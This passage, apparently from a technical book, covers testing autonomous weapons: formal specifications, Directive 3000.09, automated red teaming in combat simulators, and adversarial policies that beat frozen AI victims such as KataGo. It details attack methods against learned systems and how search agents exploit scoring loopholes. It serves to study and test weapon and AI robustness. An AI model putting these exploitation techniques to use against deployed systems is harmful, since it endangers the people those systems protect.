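Starting the clock when the weapon receives the order solves that problem but creates a worse one, because if an enemy jams the radio, the order never arrives and the weapon can keep firing without violating the formula. The Department of Defense lists jamming among the possible causes of failure, so testers have to include it. They could require the weapon to hold fire after ten seconds without contact, but then an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the radio.

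The formula also makes every abort permanent, whereas an operator may want to authorise a new attack an hour later. The natural repair is:

always ( abort → ( not release until reauthorised ) )

But the standard "until" requires the second event to happen eventually. A weapon that obeys the order and never receives a new authorisation would violate this formula. Testers need a weaker version, which also accepts runs in which no authorisation ever comes:

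always ( abort → ( ( not release until reauthorised ) or always not release ) )

Even this version does not cover munitions already in flight. Suppose a missile leaves its launcher 20 seconds before impact and the abort order comes 5 seconds later. The weapon releases nothing after the order, so the run passes regardless of what the missile hits. If the operator can still divert the missile, the formula should forbid the impact too. A loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives onto a target, might never release anything. It would then satisfy every version of the formula regardless of what it attacked.

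### A duty to defend

A second formula covers a weapon that fails to act. Suppose a ship's defences must fire within 15 seconds once a hostile missile comes within 10 kilometres, with d as the missile's distance in kilometres:

always ( ( hostile and d < 10 ) → eventually, within 15 seconds, fire )

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time, which leaves 5.5 kilometres for the interception. But any shot satisfies the formula, including one in the wrong direction. The formula also requires a shot even if another ship destroys the missile five seconds after it crosses the line.

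Testers can score the result instead:

always not ( hostile and d < 0.1 )

The specification requires every hostile missile to stay at least 100 metres from the ship. The search agent can try to reduce this distance, since a missile that gets within 2 kilometres is closer to causing a failure than one stopped at 8. But the agent can also cause a failure by launching 30 missiles at a ship with 20 interceptors. That failure is as trivial as the collisions in which pedestrians walked into stationary cars, so testers have to limit the size of the attack or check whether a better defence would have survived it.

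The abort rule and the duty to fire can also contradict each other. If the operator sends an abort order just as a missile crosses the 10-kilometre line, the weapon will break a rule whether or not it fires. A search that includes both rules will probably find this case early. The fault lies in the specification, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority. Giving priority to the abort order seems sensible, because the operator may have realised that the "missile" is an airliner, but it also lets an enemy who can forge the order get a missile through.

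### What the weapon could have known

These formulas depend on which objects are "hostile". The simulator's designers label those objects in advance, but the weapon has to infer which ones are hostile from radar returns and camera images.

If the specification uses the simulator's labels, the search agent can produce a civilian lorry that looks like a missile launcher to every sensor. When the weapon fires at it, the run counts as a failure, although no software could have told the two apart. If the specification uses the weapon's own classifications instead, the search records no failures even for a weapon that classifies every lorry as a launcher.

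One solution is to use the true labels to find the failures, then ask whether a competent observer with the same sensor data would have held fire. Testers of automated vehicles can similarly use a reference driver to identify avoidable crashes. For a weapon, the unavoidable failures also matter, because if nobody could distinguish the lorry from the launcher, the remedy may be a better sensor or a decision not to use the weapon near lorries. Testers should therefore list these cases separately instead of discarding them.

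The mix of objects in the scenario also affects how often the weapon is wrong. Suppose it recognises 95% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for enemy ones.

| | Test with equal numbers | Road where 2% of vehicles are enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles per 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Enemy vehicles identified as enemy | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles identified as enemy | 10 | 19.6 |
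| Share of identified targets that are civilian | 2% | 51% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both columns, but on the road about half of the vehicles it selects belong to civilians, because there are many more civilian vehicles to misidentify.

Even the true labels depend on the scenario's designers. If they give rifles to every enemy fighter and to no civilians, a weapon that identifies fighters only by their rifles will pass the test but fail in a district where farmers carry rifles. Searching within that simulator would not expose this weakness, because none of its civilians is armed.

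### What the commander intended

Testers can identify an unintended engagement only if they also know what the commander intended. For example, a weapon might destroy the same warehouse and kill the same two night guards in two different runs. The engagement is intended if the commander knew about the guards and judged that the strike was still lawful, but unintended if the weapon chose the warehouse itself and the commander had never heard of it.

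Testers can deal with some of this by writing the commander's intent into the scenario before the run, as a list of permitted targets, an area, a time limit and a ceiling on expected civilian harm. But nobody can list everything a weapon might encounter, and a search agent is good at finding cases the list leaves out. An order permitting attacks on missile launchers, for example, may not settle whether the commander meant to include a broken launcher that a civilian crew is towing away for scrap.

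Officers could judge such cases after the run, but a search produces too many of them. At five minutes per run, one officer would need about 1,700 hours to label as many tests as Kim and colleagues ran on Apollo's driving software. Testers could have officers label a sample and train a classifier to imitate them. The search agent would then look for runs that the classifier rates as bad, including some that it rates wrongly, so officers would still have to review the worst results. Disagreements among the officers would help testers find orders that need clearer wording.

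### Proportionality and the laws of war in code

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Both "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could foresee, so the number of people who died does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

A tester who wanted a numerical score might write it as

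ρ = w · A − H

where A is the anticipated advantage, H is the expected number of civilian casualties and w is the number of casualties that one unit of advantage can justify. Nobody has agreed on a unit for A or a value for w. Suppose one strike has an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 4, while another has an advantage of 3 and an expected harm of 2.

| w | First strike | Second strike |
|---|---|---|
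| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −1.7 |

If w is 1, both strikes are lawful. If w is 0.5, only the second is a violation, and if w is 0.1, both are violations and the first is worse. The attacks that a search agent returns as the worst failures would therefore depend on a number that the tester made up. Testers can measure whether a weapon stays below a casualty ceiling that a commander has set, but that tests whether the weapon follows an order. An attack below the ceiling can still be disproportionate if the target has little military value.

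The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known attempt to turn such rules into software, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the weapon carries it out:

permission to fire ⇔ the attack breaks no prohibition, and at least one obligation requires it

The prohibitions come mainly from the law of war, and the obligations from the rules of engagement and mission orders. The weapon holds fire unless an obligation requires it to shoot. This structure makes it easy for a tester to turn each prohibition into a separate formula and search for violations of it.

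Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, objected that machines lack the perception and judgement that these rules require. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey noted that the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no positive description to work from. I think this objection is stronger against using the governor as a safeguard than against using it as a source of test cases. If a camera mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit the shot. A tester knows who the farmer is, and can find the error by comparing the governor's inputs with the simulator's labels.

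For proportionality, however, the simulator contains no true value of w to compare with the weapon's choice, so human judges have to decide whether that choice was a failure.

### Safety and the mission together

A weapon that never fires satisfies every rule against unlawful or unauthorised attacks, but it can't defend anything. The Department of Defense anticipated this. Under the directive, minimising failures means bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. As a pair of requirements:

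P(unintended engagement) ≤ α and P(mission success) ≥ β

The directive gives no values for α or β. It makes the department's research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Suppose testers run two versions of a ship's defence software against 1,000 simulated attacks. Version 1 stops 900 of them but fires on a friendly aircraft in three runs. Version 2 stops only 400 but never fires on a friendly aircraft. If testers assign 1 penalty point to each missed attack and 10 to each friendly-fire incident, version 1 gets 130 points and version 2 gets 600. Version 2 becomes the better choice when the friendly-fire penalty exceeds about 167 points. At 200, for example, version 1 gets 700 points. No experiment can determine what the penalty should be. The commander ought to make that decision, and testers who report only the total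 hide it from the commander.

A search agent will also exploit a combined score. If a wasted munition earns it 1 point and a friendly-fire incident 50, then 60 wasted munitions outscore one friendly-fire incident. Since decoys are easy to add, the search will probably return swarms of decoys and leave the friendly-fire flaw unexplored. If the 50 is raised to 5,000, the search will probably neglect wasted munitions instead. It is safer to search for each kind of failure separately, or to use an algorithm such as NSGA-II that keeps several objectives apart, as the Michigan researchers did with their convoy.

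Separate scores can still have loopholes. A search agent rewarded for civilian casualties can wait until the weapon drops a bomb on an empty field, then send a crowd running into the field before the bomb lands. To rule this out, testers can count only the harm that was foreseeable at the last moment the weapon could have called off the attack. That moment is earlier for a bomb than for a missile with a data link, so the specification has to change with the munition.

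### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testing

The Department of Defense requires rigorous verification and realistic testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Tests should give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They should also show that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

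The original 2012 directive required measures that would "ensure" these results. In a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the 2023 version requires them only to "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording better reflects what tests can achieve, but is difficult to enforce because it sets no number. A tester could run 3,000 simulations without an unintended engagement and conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but the directive does not specify whether that is sufficient.

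The phrase about countermeasures and the limit on area were also new in 2023. The 2012 text mentioned adaptive adversaries without describing what they might do. The countermeasures phrase makes the requirement more concrete, but it also lets testers leave out countermeasures they consider impracticable. The word "adaptive" implies an enemy who changes tactics after seeing how the weapon behaves. A search that fixes its disturbances before each run does not represent such an enemy.

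Other parts of the directive suit automated search well. Testing must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which automated search is meant to find. After initial operational testing, any change to the software requires checks that critical safety features still work, using modelling, simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. The weapon's owner must also arrange monitoring to detect when changes in the system or its surroundings require more tests.

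Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some do not, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships against missile attacks. A modified version of an approved weapon may need a new review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

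Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. Better tests would address only part of that criticism, because a simulation can show that a weapon attacks ambulances but not who should be held accountable.

### The 2026 rewrite

Congress has since included a policy on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, a provision the Institute for Law & AI lists as notable. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may already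 be out of date.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI used in national security. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". To test for robustness in this sense, a tester would have to let the search agent go beyond the disturbances that the weapon's designers planned for.

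The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Testers would then need a specification for software that doesn't fire weapons. A target list that included a hospital would presumably count as a failure even if an officer noticed the hospital and removed it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the directive's 2023 text, this disagreement matters more for the senior review than for testing, because the testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

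Practice can also fall short of the written policy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office assessed the projects against a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage, so the results do not show that any weapon violated Directive 3000.09.

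A week after the president signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). One of his concerns was that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians or allied troops, which could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. A single unintended engagement would be enough for such an enemy, and it is also what the tester's search agent is looking for.

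## Learned opponents as automated red teams in combat simulation

Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, unlike gusts of wind or sensor errors. Armed forces have long used *red teams*, groups of people who play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan or system. By convention, Red is the enemy and Blue is one's own side. In *automated red teaming*, a program plays Red in simulated battles, and a search algorithm changes Red's behaviour to increase the damage it does. The Patuxent River researchers did something similar in 1994 when they evolved the flight path of a hostile interceptor.

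A learned opponent can help train a system, give people an enemy to practise against, or find weaknesses in a finished system. These uses are easy to confuse because one simulated enemy could in principle serve all three. But training calls for a varied opponent that is not much stronger than the system, which learns little if it always loses in the same way. Testers want the most damaging opponent, even if it wins by a trick that works against only one system. Training also changes the system's flaws, so it doesn't leave engineers with a list of them.

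### Evolving a Red force

In *Breaking Blue* (2004), Upton, Johnson and McDonald used automated red teaming to test a plan for guarding a fixed structure. They described each Red force by a list of numbers that set its behaviour, and kept Blue's settings unchanged. An evolutionary algorithm held 80 Red forces at a time and made new ones by mutation and tournament selection. It scored each force by its average result over 50 simulated battles, because chance affects any single battle. The search ran for 25 generations, for a total of 100,000 battles (80 × 50 × 25).

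A score based on 50 battles is still noisy. Suppose the score is the share of battles in which Red gets in, and all 80 Red forces have a true success rate of 50%. The best of them would still score about 67% by luck, so analysts should test the winner in new battles before trusting its score.

The aim was to find weaknesses in a security plan, not in an autonomous system. Upton and colleagues concluded that a fixed list of numbers limited the variety of Red's tactics, and proposed letting the algorithm change the structure of Red's behaviour as well as the numbers.

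DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, coined the term "automated red teaming" in 2007. Its framework connects an evolutionary algorithm to a combat simulator and runs many battles in parallel. In an experiment on urban fighting, changing only Red's behavioural parameters improved its survivability by 27%. The researchers suggested that Blue could use such findings to refine its tactics. The figure does not show how much more harm Red did, because a force can also survive by avoiding combat.

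The DSO framework mainly uses MANA, a simulator from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. MANA moves units across a grid according to their "personalities", lists of numbers that mostly range from −100 to 100. A positive number draws a unit towards something, such as an enemy or a friend, and a negative number drives it away.

Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, used MANA and their own genetic algorithm on a scenario from DSO. Three patrol boats guard a coast, and unarmed Red boats try to land. A patrol boat follows a set route until it detects a Red boat, then chases it. The algorithm adjusted Red's personalities to maximise

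S × N² − C + N

where S is the share of runs in which at least one Red boat lands, N is the number of Red boats and C is the average number lost.

With five boats, the searches ended close to the maximum score of 30. With two boats, the maximum is 6, and the searches ended between 5 and 6. A score of 5 is possible only if Red lands in at least 75% of runs, so even two unarmed boats usually got through, by going around the patrols. Larger groups used some boats as decoys, and the others landed while the patrols were busy.

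The formula itself favours decoys in larger groups. With two boats, losing one counts against Red as much as a 25-point drop in its success rate, but with five boats it counts only as much as a 4-point drop. Each run also ended as soon as one boat landed, so a decoy that the patrols were about to catch counted as a survivor. The decoys worked because the simulated patrols chase whatever they detect. A real commander might forbid this after the first attack, but the finding is still useful because a planner can use it to forbid such chases beforehand.

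### Evolving the routes of attacking vessels

Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010), in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, went beyond personalities and evolved the routes of Red's vessels. Seven Blue vessels patrolled an anchorage with ten merchant ships, and five Red craft attacked from the north and south. The algorithm, NSGA-II, chose each craft's start and end points and one to five waypoints between them. Its two objectives were to maximize the number of merchant ships sunk and minimize the number of Red craft lost. Each search ran 20,000 plans 30 times each, for a total of 600,000 simulated battles.

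An earlier study of the same anchorage had found that routes with three waypoints worked best. Decraene and colleagues found that this was probably because the simulation stopped before the craft could reach a fourth. They expected more elaborate routes when they raised the limit from 250 time steps to 2,000, but 137 of the 139 best plans used a single waypoint. In one of these plans, Red lost one craft on average and sank about five merchant ships.

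They suspected that the anchorage was too small for complicated routes to help, so they enlarged it, doubled the number of merchant ships to 20 and sent in a single Red vessel. This time 43 of the 46 best plans used at least two waypoints. In one, the vessel followed five waypoints through gaps in the patrols, sank nine ships on average and escaped in 80% of runs.

This finding exposes a weakness in a patrol plan, but it depends on Blue repeating the same patrol paths in every battle. The algorithm had hundreds of thousands of battles in which to find the gaps, whereas a real attacker would have to learn the patrol schedule by watching it. Blue could remove the weakness by varying the schedule. Red also fixed its route before each battle, so it could not choose a new one if Blue did something unexpected.

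### When both sides adapt

If only Red evolves, analysts still have to repair Blue's plan by hand. *Co-evolution* lets both sides adapt. The algorithm keeps a population of strategies for each side, scores each strategy by how well it does against the other side, and breeds new ones from the best. This takes far more computing time than evolving Red alone, and Decraene and colleagues note that tactics evolved to cope with many enemies may be only average against each of them.

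Co-evolution can also go round in circles. Suppose Red and Blue play rock-paper-scissors, and each side in turn switches to whatever beats the other's current move:

| Step | Blue plays | Red plays | Who has just switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | Scissors | – |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Red |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Blue |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Red |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | Blue |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Red |
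| 6 | Rock | Scissors | Blue |

Every switch turns a loss into a win, so each side seems to be improving, but after six switches they are back where they started. This is called *cycling*. Red has also *forgotten* how to beat rock. It could do so at step 1, but by step 3 Blue no longer played rock, so Red got no reward for keeping that ability. At every step, the side that has just switched has a strategy that works only against its current opponent. Red's paper at step 1 wins every game against rock and loses every game against scissors.

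The coastal patrol could produce the same pattern. Red uses decoys against patrols that chase everything. Blue learns to hold its stations, so Red learns to slip a lone boat between them. Blue then learns to chase again, and Red goes back to using decoys. A tester who stopped this process at an arbitrary moment would report whichever weakness was the latest.

The usual remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents and score each new strategy against all or a sample of them. Suppose Red faces an archive of 100 Blue players, of which 40 play rock, 35 paper and 25 scissors. Paper wins 40 games and loses 25, for a net score of +15. Rock scores 25 − 35 = −10, and scissors scores 35 − 40 = −5. Red therefore adds a paper player to its own archive, and Blue responds to Red's archive in the same way. If both sides continue, each move's share of both archives approaches one third, where neither side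 can gain by favouring any move. The newest player is still predictable because it makes only one move, so a tester should use the whole archive as the opponent.

In *Red teaming with coevolution*, Hingston and Preuss (2011) argue that red teaming needs its own co-evolution algorithms because analysts want to understand the options open to each side. Their algorithm evolves strong strategies together with the most dangerous replies to them. The replies may be more useful to a planner than the strategies, since they show how a plan that looks good could fail.

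### The AlphaDogfight trials

The best-known learned opponents in air combat came from the AlphaDogfight trials of 2019 and 2020, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and the series of practice opponents that APL built. The simplest opponent flew straight and level. A scripted one chose from a set of tactics, such as braking hard to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced learned through *self-play*, by fighting earlier versions of itself.

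APL's training software, the Coliseum, kept those earlier versions in an archive. A new version fought them until it won a large enough share of its games, and then the software added a copy to the archive. The software used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to pick strong opponents more often than weak ones. DeMay and colleagues say that preventing overfitting requires a varied set of opponents of similar skill.

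However, an Elo rating doesn't show which opponents a player can beat. Rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating in a balanced archive, although each always loses to one of the others. A rating averages over opponents, so a generally weak player with one trick that defeats the newest pilot will have a low rating and seldom be picked as an opponent. That may be acceptable in training, but a tester would want to find that player.

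Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its enemy was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose. The damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, so an attack from 500 feet did twice as much damage per second as one from 1,750. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

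Even at its far end the cone is only about 105 feet across, so an untrained agent hardly ever scores and gets no guidance from the reward. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, added rewards for good positioning. They trained several specialised agents with different rewards, plus a selector that switched between them during the fight. APL preferred to start with easier tasks and make them harder, because hand-made rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

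In the final, in August 2020, the program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, by five fights to none. If the two were evenly matched, the program would win all five fights about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the simulator gave the program its enemy's exact position, which real sensors cannot do, and Heron's main strength was accurate gun attacks from the front. Banger survived the first passes only in the last round, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight.

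APL gave the teams its opponents mainly to train their programs, but it also scored the programs against APL opponents in the first two events. This makes the early results harder to interpret, because a program could do well by learning how its practice opponents behaved. The later rounds, in which the teams' programs fought each other, are better evidence of general skill, though they only ranked the programs and did not list each one's flaws.

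### From the simulator to real F-16s

The trials led into Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to build trust in AI pilots. In December 2022, AI pilots made 12 test flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ACE's AI pilots practised dogfighting in the real aircraft against simulated red-team opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Later in 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test. Officials would not tell Breaking Defense how often the AI had won.

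ACE used opponents to develop a system and to measure how much pilots trusted it. Simulated opponents flown against a real aircraft could also reveal weaknesses in a particular AI pilot. But without a published win rate or list of failures, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly those opponents tested it.

AI dogfights within visual range are now routine, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI pilot was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. A few weeks later, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that AI pilots using an infrared sensor had made 27 intercepts in eight X-62A flights. These intercepts depended on a real sensor, unlike the fights in the AlphaDogfight simulator.

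### Learned tactics in recent simulations

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explored which courses of action might succeed by training teams of simulated aircraft. One level of the software flies each aircraft, and a commander level above it directs each one to fight or escape. They trained against a pool of opponents, a form of self-play called *league play*, because training against only the latest opponent can lead to cycling. Their results are meant for mission planning. The simulated aircraft stay at one altitude and have perfect information, so a tactic that succeeds in this simulation still needs testing in a more realistic one.

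In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) describe a Brazilian project that trained pairs of simulated F-16s to fight beyond visual range. The enemy pair followed rules written by experts and did not adapt. Air force pilots who reviewed recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, but the researchers warn that the trained agents may have overfitted to a predictable enemy.

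This project trains the Blue side and uses Red only as a practice opponent. The reward gives no direct credit for shooting down an enemy. It rises when Blue's aircraft point at Red's while Red's point away, and when Blue has the speed to exploit that angle. An engagement ends when any aircraft on either side is destroyed. The researchers report rewards and engagement lengths but no win rate, so their results are better evidence that Blue positions itself well than that it wins.

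The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has connected large language models to AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, which the American defence community commonly uses to simulate weapons and battles. Normally an analyst writes a plan for each side, codes it into AFSIM and studies the result. According to APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, a language model can take over the analyst's role. The test scenario has two Blue players and one Red player, and either a person or a model can play any of them. APL says this could cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to as little as a few days.

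The purpose is to help people think through plans, and a person who plays against a model also gets practice. No autonomous system is under test. Unlike an evolved opponent, a language model that plays Red isn't optimized to find the play that hurts Blue most unless someone adds a search. If it kept to sensible moves, as gpt-5-mini may have done with the magnet controller, it would be a believable enemy for an exercise but would miss strange attacks.

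The label "red teaming" does not reliably indicate a program's purpose either. In *Invoking "ARTeMIS"*, Upton, McDonald and colleagues (2017) describe an automated red-teaming program and demonstrate it by searching for the number, speed and sensors of the drones that a Blue convoy needs to find Red's missile launchers. The search produced 26 alternative Blue designs that trade cost against performance, but no new Red tactics.

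### Red teams for battlefield AI

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) looks for weaknesses in particular systems, starting with a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. Its red team consists of people with a growing set of tools. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly attacked AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA wants to know which attacks still work in the field.

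The red team may combine physical tricks, such as camouflage and decoys, with attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also tamper with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data.

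Each system gets nine months of exercises, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the attack's time and cost on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ sum to 1. The ground vehicle's performance is its average speed. The final experiment should raise R by 40% over the first.

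Suppose the vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour normally and 10 under attack, so P is 0.5. If the weight on P is 0.5, the other weights are 0.25 each, and T and C are both 0.4, then R = 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2. The red team could reach the 40% target by slowing the vehicle to about 5 kilometres per hour. It could also leave the speed at 10 and cut T and C to about 0.14 each. The second result would not reveal a worse weakness in the vehicle, though a cheap attack matters because more enemies can afford it. DARPA would therefore need to report the three quantities separately. (For the drone, the slides list mission failure rate as the performance under attack. That would make R fall as attacks improved, so they presumably mean the success rate.)

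DARPA also wants SABER to include a software agent that receives information about a system and recommends which attack tools to use, so that the team doesn't have to pick them at random. The agent would choose among known techniques, whereas the evolutionary searches looked for new tactics inside a simulator. The SABER team would then carry out the attacks on real vehicles, which avoids false alarms caused by a simulator's simplifications but allows far fewer attempts.

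DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the organisers will vary how much information they give the red team about its target, to measure the effect of different levels of access. This should help to separate attacks that an enemy could mount after watching the vehicle from those that would require stolen files.

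## Weaknesses that appear only to an opponent trained against the system

Some opponents beat a system without being good at the task, by exploiting a mistake in the system that ordinary opponents never provoke. Researchers call a strategy trained to do this to one fixed system an *adversarial policy*. Experiments with adversarial policies, mostly in games, are the closest public test of what a determined enemy could do to a system that performs well against everyone else.

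### Training against a frozen victim

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) takes a finished system, called the *victim*, and freezes it so that it stops learning. A new opponent then plays against the victim many times and earns a reward only for winning. The paper points out that freezing is realistic because engineers normally validate a safety-critical model and then stop changing it.

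It also simplifies the mathematics. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the opponent's action a and the victim's action v. If the victim's policy π never changes, the opponent faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s)

where T gives the probabilities of the next state. This is a Markov decision process like the one in adaptive stress testing, except that an adversarial policy pays no penalty for unlikely moves.

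Researchers need to compare a trained opponent's win rate with those of ordinary opponents and opponents that act at random. If the victim also does badly against ordinary opponents, the attack shows only that the victim is weak. The random opponents are needed because some systems fail whenever they meet anything unfamiliar. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a cooperating team failed far more often when a single member acted at random. An attacker who hijacks a team member may therefore do most of the damage without a clever strategy.

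The victim's *exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against perfect play. If perfect players would each win half their games, an opponent that beats the victim 97% of the time shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Training an opponent gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more.

### Simulated robots that lost to a fallen opponent

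Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against robots in a physics simulator. The robots had learned by self-play against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that made no effort to move won less than 1% of games, so being on the ground was not enough to win.

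The researchers then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with fixed values, so that it could no longer see the blocker.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner perform worse against a normal blocker but protected it almost completely from the adversarial one. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Testers could check other systems the same way, by replaying a failure with the opponent hidden from the system.

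The attack did not always succeed. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 instead of 24, though a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

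Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's success rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had originally, by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. They saw some progress in this because the new blocker had to interfere physically.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and a tree search to look ahead. The number of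 *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They used the network inside their own tree search to predict KataGo's replies. Their program began by playing randomly and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so they trained it first against early versions, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

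The first attacker trained against KataGo used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When KataGo was then barred from passing while the result was still open, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched version, this time spending about 14% as much as KataGo's training had cost. The new attacker led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attack also worked with the patch removed:

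| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
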